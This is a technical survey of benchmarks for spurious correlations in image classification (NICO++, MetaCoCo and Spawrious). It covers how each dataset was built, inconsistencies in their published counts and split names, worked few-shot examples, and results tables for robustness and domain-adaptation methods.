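IRM and group DRO help a great deal on Waterbirds but not at all on NICO++, probably because every Waterbirds test group also occurs in training, so a method can prepare for the test by giving the rare groups more weight. In NICO++, the training photographs are taken on grass, in water, outdoors or in dim light, and reweighting them does not add the autumn scenes that appear in the test. Rank2Replace, which acts on parts of the image instead of on groups, improves on ERM on both datasets.

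Feng and colleagues also removed exact duplicates, which reduced the six public contexts from 88,866 images to 86,718. When copies of an image had conflicting labels, they discarded every copy. Without deduplication, the same file can appear in both training and test, but this should have little effect on scores because only about 2% of the images are affected.

Lyou and colleagues achieved the highest scores by training an image network to place every picture of a class near one fixed point, which CLIP computes from the phrase "a photo of a" followed by the class name. The point is the same for all contexts, so training favors discarding features that differ between contexts. The method averaged 95.7% over the six contexts with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and 97.5% with CLIP's image network. Both averages exceed the 2023 oracle's 89.3%, so the oracle's score is not an upper limit.

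Part of the difference was there before Lyou and colleagues applied their method. They got 82.5% by retraining only the last layer of a pretrained ResNet-50, five points more than Zhang and colleagues got by training the whole network with ERM. Lyou and colleagues caution that the pretraining data may have included similar scenes.

Other recent papers use parts of the dataset to study narrower questions. *TaskVICL* (2026) pairs a question about the object in each of 5,040 photographs with a question about the object's context. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) describes a model trained on vehicles cut out of MSCOCO photographs and placed on varied backgrounds, then tested on the vehicles in NICO++. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) uses photographs of foxes and wolves, with the grass, outdoor, rock and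 water contexts for training and the autumn and dim contexts for testing.

The fox and wolf subset shows how weak the link between class and context can be. In the full dataset, those four training contexts hold 900 foxes and 831 wolves. Foxes are more common on grass and in the outdoor pictures, and wolves on rock and in water. A classifier that always guessed the more common animal in each context would be right 64% of the time, compared with 95% for one that used only the background in Waterbirds. The Spawrious paper makes the related criticism that NICO has no explicit correlation between class and context. A model may misclassify a fox in autumn because the leaves and light are unfamiliar, without having learned a shortcut.

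## MetaCoCo: recognising new classes from a few examples when contexts change

NICO and NICO++ test a classifier on classes it was trained on, but in new contexts. *MetaCoCo* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a dataset in which the classes are new as well. It tests few-shot classification, where a network trained on some classes has to recognise others from only one or a few labelled images of each. Context could matter more here than in ordinary training, because a single photograph of a dog on grass doesn't show whether the label "dog" refers to the animal or the grass.

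### One episode, step by step

Researchers test few-shot classifiers in episodes. A 5-way 1-shot episode has five new classes, with one labelled image of each in the support set. The network then has to classify other images of the same classes, which make up the query set. Random guessing gives 20% accuracy.

A prototypical network, one of the simplest methods, decides by distance:

1. It computes the features $z(x)$ of each image $x$.
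2. For each class $n$, it averages the features of the $K$ support images. The average is the class's prototype, $p_n = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in n} z(x_i)$.
3. It measures how far the query image is from every prototype and converts the distances into probabilities:

$$P(n \mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert z(x) - p_n\rVert^2\right)}{\sum_{m}\exp\left(-\lVert z(x) - p_m\rVert^2\right)}$$

During training, the network adjusts its parameters over many episodes made from the training classes to give the correct class a higher probability. During the test, the parameters stay fixed and only the prototypes are new.

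Suppose the features are two numbers, one for the object's shape and one for the amount of grass. The query is a cat on grass, with features (2, 2).

| Support image | Features | Squared distance to the query | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | (1, 2) | 1 | 95% |
| Cat on a sofa | (2, 0) | 4 | 5% |
| Horse on sand | (4, 0) | 8 | 0.1% |
| Car in a street | (7, 0) | 29 | about 0% |
| Bicycle on a road | (9, 0) | 53 | about 0% |

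The shape feature matches the cat exactly, but the network predicts "dog" because the difference in grass outweighs the difference in shape. More support images help if their contexts vary. With five images per class in mixed contexts, so that every prototype has a grass value of 1, the probability of "cat" rises to 72%. If all five dogs were on grass and all five cats on sofas, the prediction would not change.

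### A hundred classes, with the most photographed ones for training

Zhang and colleagues took 100 classes of common objects from DomainNet and 155 contexts from WordNet, choosing adjectives and nouns that often go with those classes. They collected the photographs as for NICO++, using search phrases and two annotators per image. They spent some 2,500 hours filtering about a million downloaded images. The most common contexts are the six shared contexts in the public release of NICO++.

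MetaCoCo's published image counts don't agree. The stated total is 175,637, but the training, validation and test sets (156,666, 5,839 and 12,268) add up to 174,773. The difference of 864 equals the number of toilet pictures, the smallest training class, so the training count probably leaves that class out. The paper's per-class counts add up to a third total, 175,415. The differences between the totals are too small to change the results much. The text also gives the size as "17.6k" in two places, which must be a slip for 176k.

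How the classes were divided matters more. The 64 classes with the most images are for training, the next 20 for testing and the last 16 for validation. People photograph animals and vehicles a lot, so these make up 42 of the 64 training classes. The test classes are mostly clothes and household objects, such as sweaters, sinks, forks and curtains, and the only animals are rats and shrimps. Dogs and cats are both training classes, so the episode above couldn't occur in the test. A network therefore has to apply what it learned from classes such as lions and buses to classes such as forks and curtains, which would be hard even if contexts never changed.

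### Low scores, and what might cause them

Zhang and colleagues shrank all images to 84 × 84 pixels and tested each method on 3,000 episodes. The table shows some of the 5-way results.

| Method | Network | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network | ResNet-18 | 43.14% | 57.84% |
| MAML, which learns parameters that adapt in a few steps | ResNet-12 | 45.01% | 54.21% |
| Ordinary training, then a new output layer | ResNet-12 | 46.78% | 60.78% |
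| SimCLR, which learns from images without labels | ResNet-50 | 58.12% | 71.21% |
| PUTM | ResNet-18 | 60.23% | 72.36% |

PUTM, the best method, is transductive, meaning it processes all the query images in an episode together before classifying any of them. A prototypical network classifies each query image separately, so PUTM's 17-point lead in the 1-shot test comes partly from extra information.

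Self-supervised learning, in which a network trains on tasks that need no labels, gave mixed results on MetaCoCo, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that it doesn't suit this problem. They added such tasks, for example recognising how far an image has been rotated, to prototypical networks in eight variants. In the 1-shot test, accuracy rose in five variants and fell in three, by at most 2.5 points either way. SimCLR and a similar method, MoCo, were among the best methods tested, but they used a larger network.

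Methods for cross-domain few-shot learning, where the new classes come from a different kind of image, helped little. One, ATA, lowered all six scores of the three methods it was added to. Another, FT, raised three scores and lowered three, with changes between −4.8 and +4.0 points.

IFSL is the most relevant of the specialised methods because it targets spurious correlations directly. According to the meta-review of *Interventional Few-Shot Learning* (NeurIPS 2020), the paper's central claim is that knowledge from earlier training acts as a confounder, a hidden influence that distorts the link between features and labels. For example, if grass helped to separate the training classes, the network will keep responding to grass when it learns new ones. IFSL tries to correct for this by averaging predictions over separate blocks of features and over the training classes.

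| Method | 1-shot, without and with IFSL | 5-shot, without and with IFSL |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | 44.09%, 43.42% | 53.98%, 55.00% |
| MTL | 43.80%, 43.42% | 57.18%, 56.90% |
| Matching network | 43.72%, 44.11% | 56.12%, 55.86% |
| SIB | 48.43%, 47.97% | 58.53%, 58.41% |

Each score has a margin of error of about half a point, so two scores must differ by around 0.7 points for the difference to be unlikely to be chance. Only MAML's 5-shot gain is that large, so IFSL has almost no effect on MetaCoCo. Two of IFSL's NeurIPS (2020) reviewers had already raised points that may be relevant. One thought it unclear which kind of confounding the method can remove, and the other asked for separate tests of its two adjustments.

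Zhang and colleagues also point out that every method scores lower on MetaCoCo than on older few-shot benchmarks, and they attribute this to spurious correlations. But the change from animals to household objects could also lower the scores, as could forks that cover only a few pixels after the images are shrunk. One method, Versa, does badly when the number of classes goes up, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that context matters more in harder tasks. But its accuracy in the 10-way 1-shot test is 10.00 ± 0.00% with all three networks. A method that scores exactly at the guessing rate in every episode is almost certainly giving the same answer to every image, so the training had probably failed.

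The MetaCoCo paper also calls it surprising that larger networks don't always do better. In the 5-shot test, prototypical networks scored 59.50% with ResNet-12 and 57.84% with ResNet-18. However, the paper's ResNet-12 has wider layers than its ResNet-18 and, unlike it, uses DropBlock, which switches off parts of the network during training to prevent memorisation. These differences could explain the result without any effect from context.

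### Episodes with matching and mismatched contexts

One experiment in the paper comes much closer to isolating context. Zhang and colleagues compared episodes in which the support and query images have the same contexts with episodes in which the contexts differ. Both kinds of episode use the same test classes, so class difficulty should largely cancel out. They report higher accuracy with matching contexts in both the 1-shot and 5-shot tests. They show these scores only as a chart, and the main tables don't separate the two kinds of episode.

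How much we can learn about shortcuts from this depends on which contexts appear together in an episode. We can show this by adding a third feature, for snow, to the two-feature example.

| Contexts in the episode | Probability of "cat" for a cat |
|---|---|
| Query cat on a sofa, like the support cat | 98% |
| Query cat and all five support images on grass | 72% |
| Query cat on snow, which no support image shows | 98% |
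| Query cat on grass, like the support dog | 5% |

The contexts match in the first two rows and differ in the last two. They reveal the correct class only in the first row and suggest a wrong one only in the last. Snow does no harm in this example because it adds the same amount to the distance from every prototype, though in a real network it might also make the cat harder to recognise. An average over mismatched episodes therefore mixes cases where the context suggests the wrong class with cases where it suggests none.

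Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024), in *Benchmarking Spurious Bias in Few-Shot Image Classifiers*, separate these cases. They object to randomly drawn episodes because a correlation that holds for most test images will hold in most episodes too, which rewards classifiers that rely on it. Their framework, FewSTAB, builds episodes from existing datasets:

1. A vision-language model writes a caption for every test image, and a program extracts the nouns and adjectives as attributes.
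2. Each class in the episode gets one attribute, such as "blue" for vases and "green" for bowls. All its support images have that attribute and none has the attribute of another class.
3. The query images lack their own class's attribute and show another class's instead, such as a green vase.
4. Among the possible query images, FewSTAB prefers those with the fewest other common attributes, which might offer the classifier a different shortcut.

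Zheng and colleagues found that query images expose shortcuts more effectively when they contain an attribute associated with another class than when they only lack the one associated with their own. They report the accuracy of the worst class in each episode, averaged over episodes. Like worst-group accuracy, this number tends to fall below the true minimum, so it is best used for comparing methods.

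*SpurAudio* (2026) finds similar evidence in sound by testing few-shot classifiers on recordings with controlled background noise. In its standard test, not all backgrounds from the support set appear behind query recordings of other classes. When all of them did, accuracy fell further for every method. The accuracy gap between matching and changed backgrounds also grew as the correlation between background and class became stronger. These results are better evidence of reliance on backgrounds than a single comparison of matched and mismatched episodes, but they don't show how large the effect is for images.

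Another problem with MetaCoCo is that most of its test contexts aren't backgrounds. For 18 of the 20 test classes, the contexts describe the object's colour, material, size, shape or state. For example, laptops can be "black", "open" or "on", and forks can be "silver" or "plastic". The most common context, "white", covers almost a quarter of the test images and appears in 17 of the classes. Only rats and shrimps, which make up 11% of the images, have contexts such as "in forest" or "water". An episode with five classes drawn at random from the 20 includes neither animal 55% of the time and both only 5% of the time.

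A mismatched episode will therefore typically show a white sweater in the support set and a red one in the query set. The labels don't control the background, so both sweaters might be hanging in the same wardrobe. A network that ignored backgrounds could still do worse in such an episode, because the two sweaters look less alike. Relying on colour is also a shortcut, since colour doesn't define a sweater. But the drop in accuracy is weak evidence that a network relies on backgrounds, even though the dataset's standard example is a dog on grass.

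### What the CLIP similarity measures

To compare MetaCoCo with other few-shot datasets, Zhang and colleagues used CLIP. It converts an image and a text into two lists of numbers, $u$ and $v$, that should point in similar directions when the text fits the image. They computed the cosine similarity between each image and its class name,

$$s = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

and averaged it over the dataset. MetaCoCo had the lowest average of the 18 datasets they compared.

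| Dataset | Images | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| CUB | Birds | 0.266 |
| Omniglot | Handwritten characters | 0.212 |
| miniImageNet | A selection from ImageNet | 0.211 |
| ChestX | Chest X-rays | 0.183 |
| Quick Draw | Quick sketches | 0.168 |
| Stanford Cars | Car models | 0.164 |
| MetaCoCo | Objects in contexts | 0.142 |

They interpret the low value as a sign of strong spurious correlation, because the context makes the image match its class name less closely. The other datasets don't fit this interpretation. Quick Draw has the third-lowest value although its sketches have no scenery, and CUB has the highest although its birds are often photographed in their habitats.

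The measure can't detect a correlation between classes and contexts because it averages scores for individual images, without measuring how often each class appears in each context. Suppose a dataset has 100 images of cows and 100 of camels, and CLIP gives every image the same similarity to its class name, whether the animal is on grass or on sand. The average is then the same whether 50% or 95% of the cows are on grass.

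Ordinary properties of photographs and their labels would also lower it. A fork on a laid table takes up little of the picture, so "fork" describes the whole image poorly. A kitchen photograph may show a sink, a cabinet and a bowl, all of them test classes, but its label names only one. An image with the wrong label will usually match its class name badly, though the check by two annotators should have limited such errors. Class names can also be ambiguous, as with "seal", "tie" and "frame".

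Zhang and colleagues also found that MetaCoCo's images are slightly more similar to their context names than to their class names. This suggests that the contexts are visible, which the annotators had already checked, but not that the contexts predict the class. The other datasets have no context labels, so this result can't be compared with theirs.

Based on the published counts, always choosing the most common class for a test image's context would be right about 39% of the time, compared with 7% for always choosing "rat", the largest test class. Contexts and classes are therefore clearly correlated in MetaCoCo, but some of this correlation comes from how the labels work. "Eating" appears only with rats because it isn't on any other test class's list of contexts, and "green" is the label for 456 of the 661 bushes, which are normally green anyway.

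### Later uses

*Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses MetaCoCo for a different task, testing whether a classifier can detect that an image belongs to none of its known classes. It presents a refined subset called AnimalsMetaCoCo. Each round holds back two classes as unknown and treats the rest as known. The unknown animals share at least one spurious attribute with the known ones, so a classifier that relies on that attribute may assign them to a known class. Limiting the data to animals also excludes most of the test classes whose only contexts are colours and materials.

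Few-shot methods have moved towards adapting networks that are already trained. *Data Centric Meta Learning for Robust Few Shot Generalization* (Lim, 2026) proposes a method that keeps the main network frozen at test time and updates only a small visual prompt and the classifier. MetaCoCo's published scores come from older designs that learned mainly from the benchmark's 64 training classes, so they give little indication of how such methods would handle a change of context.

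## Spawrious: dog breeds in generated scenes

*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) uses generated images, whereas NICO and MetaCoCo use photographs found by searching the web. It has four dog breeds (bulldog, corgi, dachshund and labrador) and six backgrounds (beach, desert, dirt, jungle, mountain and snow), with the same number of images for each of the 24 combinations. The classifier's task is to name the breed.

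### From prompt to picture

The pipeline has four steps:

1. A program fills in a template of the form "one [fur] [animal] [pose] [location], [time of day]" and adds fixed style words such as "hyperrealistic" and "close up". The fur can be black, brown, white or unspecified, and the dog can be sitting, running or in no particular pose.
2. Stable Diffusion v1.4, a text-to-image model, generates pictures from each prompt. A second list tells it what to avoid, including humans, cartoons, extra limbs and more than one animal.
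3. A captioning model describes each picture in a short sentence.
4. The program keeps the pictures whose caption contains the word "dog".

Four kinds of fur, three poses and six times of day make 72 prompts for each combination of breed and background. In the code that Lynch released, "bright sunny day" appears twice among the six times of day, so only 60 of the prompts are different, and about a third of the pictures should be sunny. Each combination has 3,168 pictures, or 44 per prompt if all 72 contribute equally. The dataset contains two sets of 24 combinations, which gives 2 × 24 × 3,168 = 152,064 images.

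### What the prompts control and what they leave to the generator

Generating the images makes unusual combinations of breed and scene as easy to collect as common ones. Every breed has the same number of training images, so, unlike in Waterbirds, a classifier can't improve its accuracy by favouring one class. Each test set has 25,344 images, which gives a standard error of about 0.3 points at 60% accuracy, compared with 1.9 points for the smallest group in Waterbirds. The generator also draws the dog and the scene together, so there are no cut-out edges. Researchers can add a breed or a place just by changing the prompt.

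However, each image's label comes from its prompt, and the image may show something else. *Fake it till you make it* (2022) found that Stable Diffusion misrepresents many fine-grained classes. For example, its fiddler crabs mostly lack the male's single enlarged claw. Dog breeds were an exception, possibly because the web has so many pictures of dogs. That finding comes from looking at samples, without an expert count of errors. Some Spawrious prompts also describe dogs that are rare in photographs, such as white dachshunds.

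The filter can't detect a wrong breed or background because it checks the caption only for the word "dog". A labrador passes even if the prompt specified a bulldog, and so does a dog on a lawn if the prompt specified a jungle. The filter does remove some pictures with several animals, because "dogs" doesn't count as a match. The program processes pictures in batches of four and discards the whole batch if one caption fails.

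Some links between the dog and the scene come from the prompts. The beach prompt has the dog "playing fetch", with a pier and the ocean behind it, and the snow prompt includes a cabin and a snowball. The background label therefore partly describes an activity or a nearby object, as some contexts do in NICO. The generator may also add links from the web images it was trained on. If most of the corgis in those images stood in gardens, it might draw a corgi in the desert less accurately than one in a park. Even a classifier that ignored the background could then do worse on corgis in the desert, because they are badly drawn.

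Prompts also can't keep the same dog while changing the scene. In Waterbirds and UrbanCars, researchers can paste the same cut-out onto two backgrounds, but a Spawrious picture has no separate layers. To swap backgrounds, *Inference Dynamics* had to use two other models to locate and outline each dog, then erase the dog from a second picture, fill the hole and check that no animal remained. It excluded images for which this failed.

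A newer generator wouldn't necessarily make a better dataset. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) trained ResNet-50 classifiers on pictures from a series of text-to-image models and tested them on real photographs. Accuracy tended to be lower with newer generators. The experiment measured how useful the pictures are for training, not whether they show the right breed, but it suggests that visual quality is a poor guide to either.

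### One background for each breed

Lynch and colleagues used the pictures to build six tasks, which they call splits. Three have one-to-one (O2O) correlations, where each breed has its own usual background. Write $S$ for an image's background and $C$ for its breed. For every breed $c_i$ and its usual background $s_i$, the definition is

$$\text{corr}_{\text{train}}\big(\mathbf{1}\{S=s_i\},\,\mathbf{1}\{C=c_i\}\big) > 0, \qquad \text{corr}_{\text{test}}\big(\mathbf{1}\{S=s_i\},\,\mathbf{1}\{C=c_i\}\big) < 0$$

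The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise.

The training data has two parts, called environments, which differ in how strongly breed correlates with background. In the first, 97% of each breed's pictures have the usual background, and in the second, 87% do. The rest show a generic background that all four breeds share. The table gives the backgrounds for two of the splits.

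| Breed | O2O-Hard, training | O2O-Hard, test | O2O-Medium, training | O2O-Medium, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | Jungle | Mountain | Mountain | Jungle |
| Dachshund | Mountain | Snow | Beach | Dirt |
| Labrador | Snow | Desert | Dirt | Beach |
| Corgi | Desert | Jungle | Jungle | Snow |
| Generic background | Beach | – | Desert | – |

A classifier for O2O-Hard that uses only the background would predict bulldog for jungle, dachshund for mountain, and so on, and guess at random on the beach. In the first environment, it would correctly classify the 97% of images that show a breed on its usual background and a quarter of the 3% on the beach, for a total accuracy of about 98%. Its accuracy would be about 90% in the second environment and 0% in the test, because every test image shows a breed on another breed's usual background.

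O2O-Medium differs in that its test corgis appear on snow, a background no breed has in training. Both the published table of splits and the released code show this, so it isn't a misprint. The other three breeds are tested on backgrounds that were paired with a different breed in training, but the corgi images, a quarter of the test, measure how well the classifier handles a new background. The definition above also doesn't quite fit this split, because the test has no mountain backgrounds, which leaves the test correlation between mountains and bulldogs undefined.

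### Two backgrounds for each pair of breeds

The other three splits have many-to-many (M2M) correlations. Lynch and colleagues divide the breeds into two pairs, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and four of the backgrounds into two pairs, $S_1$ and $S_2$. For both values of $j$,

$$\text{corr}_{\text{train}}\big(\mathbf{1}\{S\in S_j\},\,\mathbf{1}\{C\in C_j\}\big) = 1, \qquad \text{corr}_{\text{test}}\big(\mathbf{1}\{S\in S_j\},\,\mathbf{1}\{C\in C_j\}\big) = -1$$

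The Spawrious paper motivates this with two groups of animals that live in different regions in summer and swap places in winter. Its M2M-Easy split uses the following pairs.

| Breed | First environment | Second environment | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | Dirt | Jungle | Snow and beach |
| Dachshund | Jungle | Dirt | Snow and beach |
| Labrador | Snow | Beach | Dirt and jungle |
| Corgi | Beach | Snow | Dirt and jungle |

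Across the two training environments, dirt backgrounds appear with only two of the four breeds, bulldogs and dachshunds. A rule that uses only the background is therefore at most 50% accurate, so the classifier must also use the dog's appearance. But it can still use the background to narrow the choice to two breeds, then use the dog's appearance to choose between them. This rule is 100% accurate in both training environments and 0% accurate on the test data.

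No training image contradicts this rule. In an O2O split, about 8% of the training images show the generic background, where only the dog indicates the breed. An M2M split has no such images. Its bulldogs and dachshunds share backgrounds, so the classifier must learn to tell them apart, but it never has to distinguish a bulldog from a labrador on the same background.

A perfect correlation needs a different analysis from the one used for UrbanCars, because the formula for a cue's strength, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, becomes infinite. Alavi treats this case separately for a linear classifier. Suppose that in every training image the dog contributes a feature of size $a$ and the background one of size $b$, and that both point to the right pair. Gradient descent then approaches the classifier that separates the pairs by the widest margin, whose weights are proportional to $a$ and $b$. When the test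 reverses the background, the score for the right answer is proportional to

$$a \cdot a - b \cdot b = a^2 - b^2$$

With $a = 2$ and $b = 3$ this is −5, and the classifier chooses the wrong pair. If better pretraining raised $a$ to 4, the result would be +7. In this model, accuracy on an M2M test depends on how prominent the dog is in the network's features compared with the background.

### The same names for different splits

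The released code has the same three M2M splits, but under different names.

| Background pairs | Name in the paper | Name in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt and jungle, snow and beach | M2M-Easy | m2m_hard |
| Desert and mountain, dirt and jungle | M2M-Medium | m2m_easy |
| Beach and snow, mountain and desert | M2M-Hard | m2m_medium |

The paper and the code also have a smaller difference in how M2M-Hard assigns backgrounds. In the paper, both breeds of a pair share one background in the first environment and both move to another in the second. In the code, the two breeds always swap backgrounds, as in the table for M2M-Easy.

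It's unclear whether the published scores use the paper's split definitions or the code's. The paper's example of an M2M-Hard error is a bulldog on snow that the network classified as a labrador. In the paper's list of splits, however, M2M-Hard has bulldogs on snow only in training and labradors on snow only in the test set, so the example fits the code's m2m_hard instead. A score for "M2M-Hard", in this paper or a later one, may therefore be for the backgrounds that the paper lists as easy. The three O2O splits have the same names in the paper and the code.

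### Results with ResNet-50

Lynch and colleagues compared ERM with five methods that use the two environments. They took the implementations from DomainBed, a software package for testing classifiers on environments not used in training.

- CORAL adds a penalty when the network's features have a different mean or covariance in the two environments.
- IRM penalises features for which the best final linear layer differs between environments.
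- CausIRL starts from a causal argument but also penalises a distance between features, here between mixtures of features from the different environments.
- MMD-AAE compares the whole distribution of the features and trains an additional network, an adversarial autoencoder.
- Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group.

The table gives the accuracy on all test images, for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

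| Method | O2O-Easy | O2O-Medium | O2O-Hard | M2M-Easy | M2M-Medium | M2M-Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.49% | 76.60% | 71.32% | 83.80% | 53.05% | 58.70% | 70.16% |
| Group DRO | 80.58% | 75.96% | 76.99% | 79.96% | 61.01% | 60.86% | 72.56% |
| IRM | 75.45% | 76.39% | 74.90% | 76.15% | 67.82% | 60.93% | 71.94% |
| CORAL | 89.66% | 81.05% | 79.65% | 81.26% | 65.18% | 67.97% | 77.46% |
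| CausIRL | 89.32% | 78.64% | 80.40% | 85.76% | 63.15% | 68.93% | 77.70% |
| MMD-AAE | 78.81% | 75.33% | 72.66% | 80.55% | 59.43% | 54.39% | 70.20% |

The paper reports an average of 77.20% for CausIRL, just behind CORAL, but CausIRL's six scores average 77.70%. With either average, the difference between the two methods is too small to matter.

All the methods reached 98–99% on new images with the same combinations of breed and background as in training, but none reached 70% on M2M-Hard. The high accuracy on familiar combinations shows that the networks use the dogs' appearance, at least on the M2M splits, where the background alone can't give more than 50%.

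The mistakes are more direct evidence of a background shortcut than the drop in accuracy. On O2O-Hard, the most common error under ERM was labeling a dachshund as a labrador. The test dachshunds stand on snow, as most of the training labradors did. If the errors came only from unfamiliar combinations of breed and background, there would be no particular reason for dachshunds to be mislabeled as labradors rather than another breed.

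The difficulty names don't always match the results. ERM scored highest on M2M-Easy of all six splits, but it scored lower on M2M-Medium (53.05%) than on M2M-Hard (58.70%), as did CORAL and CausIRL. Lynch and colleagues named the splits by how well an ERM classifier did on them and offer no theoretical reason for the order. With the smaller ResNet-18, ERM scored 51.36% on M2M-Medium and 47.02% on M2M-Hard, which is the expected order. Tuning may have contributed to the reversal, since Lynch and colleagues tuned hyperparameters only on O2O-Easy and M2M-Hard and reused them on the other splits.

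Chance may also have contributed. The paper reports spreads of ±0.03 and ±0.04 for ERM's scores on the two splits. These probably mean 3 and 4 percentage points, because repeated training runs rarely agree to within a few hundredths of a point. With spreads that large, a gap of less than 6 points is weak evidence of a real difference. Variation between runs adds much more uncertainty here than the number of test images does.

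The ranking of methods depends heavily on the network. With ResNet-18, MMD-AAE had the highest average of the six methods, 71.93%, almost 9 points above ERM, but with ResNet-50 it did no better than ERM.

### What the environments can reveal

On Waterbirds, group DRO uses combinations of bird and background as its groups. In DomainBed, it uses the environments, so it has only two groups on Spawrious. In the released code, the two training portions are called "SC_group_1" and "SC_group_2".

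On an O2O split, this version can at most shift all its weight to the second environment, which would raise the share of training images with the generic background from 8% to 13%. If each combination of breed and background were its own group, there would be eight groups, and weighting them equally would raise that share to 50%. Group DRO's lead over ERM on the O2O splits, less than 3 points on average, is therefore weak evidence of how the Waterbirds version would do.

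Even the Waterbirds version of group DRO would have little to exploit on an M2M split, because all eight training groups are the same size and none goes against the pairing. Roder and Schweighofer (2026) created a similar situation in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* by removing both minority groups from the Waterbirds training set. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 82.2% to 27.6%, below ERM's 33.4%.

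Lynch and colleagues write that the change in correlation from 97% to 87% between the two environments should let a method such as IRM detect that the background is spurious. In the M2M splits, however, the link between the pairs is perfect in both environments, so a rule that uses the background to choose the pair works equally well in each.

CORAL's penalty shows the problem in numbers. With $L_e$ for the average loss in environment $e$, $\mu_e$ for the mean of the features and $\Sigma_e$ for their covariance matrix, the method minimises

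$$\tfrac{1}{2}(L_1 + L_2) + \lambda\Big(\lVert \mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \lVert \Sigma_1-\Sigma_2\rVert_F^2\Big)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that one feature is 1 when there is a jungle and 0 otherwise, and another does the same for the beach. On O2O-Hard, the mean of the jungle feature is 0.24 in the first environment and 0.22 in the second. The mean of the beach feature goes from 0.03 to 0.13. The penalty therefore falls mostly on the beach, the one background that doesn't indicate a breed.

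On the M2M-Easy layout, all four backgrounds are equally common in both environments, so the means don't differ. The covariance between "dirt" and "bulldog" is +0.19 in one environment and −0.06 in the other, and CORAL would penalise this difference. But a feature that responds to dirt and jungle alike has the same covariance with every breed in both environments, so the network can keep it without penalty, and this feature fails in the test.

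CORAL nevertheless beat ERM by 9–12 points on M2M-Medium and M2M-Hard. Those gains don't show that CORAL detected the spurious correlation. They probably have another cause, perhaps that the penalty keeps the network from fitting the training images so closely.

### Larger pretrained models

Lynch and colleagues also tried a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. With ERM it averaged 59.44%, less than either ResNet, and they took this as evidence that transformers are no more robust to spurious correlations. Later results make it unlikely that the architecture caused the low score. In *A^2*, Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026) tested DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained on images without labels. They froze each network and trained only a linear classifier on its features. Even the smallest, with 21 million parameters, outperformed the ResNet-50 trained with ERM on both hard splits.

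They also tried cropping the images. The attention map of the smallest DINOv2 network shows which parts of an image most influence the network's summary of it. They cut out two small squares where attention was highest, enlarged them and computed the features from those alone. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, needs no training images because it compares each picture (or a single crop) with a phrase naming each breed.

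| Model | O2O-Hard, average | O2O-Hard, worst group | M2M-Hard, average | M2M-Hard, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 small, whole image | 80.5% | 71.7% | 66.6% | 25.0% |
| DINOv2 small, crops | 91.0% | 80.2% | 82.4% | 58.1% |
| DINOv2 giant, whole image | 87.8% | 77.7% | 79.7% | 52.4% |
| DINOv2 giant, crops | 89.2% | 79.9% | 86.0% | 64.6% |
| DINOv2 giant, last layer retrained with group labels | 95.7% | 89.9% | 88.0% | 73.9% |
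| OpenCLIP, whole image | 89.8% | 82.0% | 92.4% | 82.1% |
| OpenCLIP, crop | 92.8% | 85.0% | 94.0% | 85.4% |

The original results did not include the worst-group column. On M2M-Hard, the small network averaged 66.6% but got only 25% right on its worst group, a single combination of breed and background. The giant network has more than 50 times as many parameters and still scored only 52.4% on its worst group.

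Cropping more than doubled the small network's worst-group accuracy on that split without changing the network. The background therefore probably causes much of the loss on whole images, although enlarging the dog could also have helped. When Rammohan and colleagues instead chose the crops with GradCAM, which finds the parts of an image a trained classifier relies on, the average fell to 50.7%, lower than for whole images. This would be expected if the classifier relied on the scenery.

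Retraining the last layer with group labels also raised the giant network's worst-group accuracy on M2M-Hard, from 52.4% to 73.9%. The choice of images for retraining, or a different penalty on the weights, may account for the gain. Balancing alone can't explain it, because the training groups are already equal in size.

OpenCLIP did best on M2M-Hard, probably because it never learned the benchmark's pairing of breeds and backgrounds. Its 94% accuracy also suggests that most of the dogs look like the breed in their label. But OpenCLIP and Stable Diffusion both learned from LAION's captioned web images. If many of those captions use a breed name loosely, Stable Diffusion could generate the wrong breed and OpenCLIP could still classify it as the labeled one.

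### Using the test images, or new backgrounds

In domain adaptation, a method may also use the test images, without their labels. DANN, for example, trains the features so that a second network can't distinguish training images from test images. CDAN also uses the predicted class, and SDAT changes how the training is optimised. *Order Matters* (2026) reports results for all six splits.

| Split | ERM | DANN | CDAN | CDAN with SDAT |
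|---|---|---|---|---|
| O2O-Easy | 68.6% | 91.4% | 91.9% | 92.9% |
| O2O-Medium | 62.6% | 57.1% | 57.0% | 54.3% |
| O2O-Hard | 62.1% | 71.1% | 70.3% | 73.7% |
| M2M-Easy | 70.2% | 91.1% | 92.9% | 83.3% |
| M2M-Medium | 45.0% | 54.8% | 58.3% | 60.3% |
| M2M-Hard | 43.0% | 39.8% | 44.3% | 53.0% |
| Average | 58.6% | 67.5% | 69.1% | 69.6% |

ERM's average is 11.6 points lower than Lynch and colleagues got with a ResNet-50. A smaller training set may be part of the reason, because the paper lists 18,664 examples for the benchmark, while the released code assembles 25,344 training images for each split.

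O2O-Medium is the only split on which all three adaptation methods did worse than ERM, by 5–8 points, and the only one whose test set includes a background missing from training. These methods try to make the test images resemble the training images. In O2O-Medium, snow appears only in the test images and mountains only in the training images, so a network might match snow to mountains. Because the dogs on the mountains were bulldogs, it would then tend to label the corgis on snow "bulldog". Accuracy for each breed would show whether this happens.

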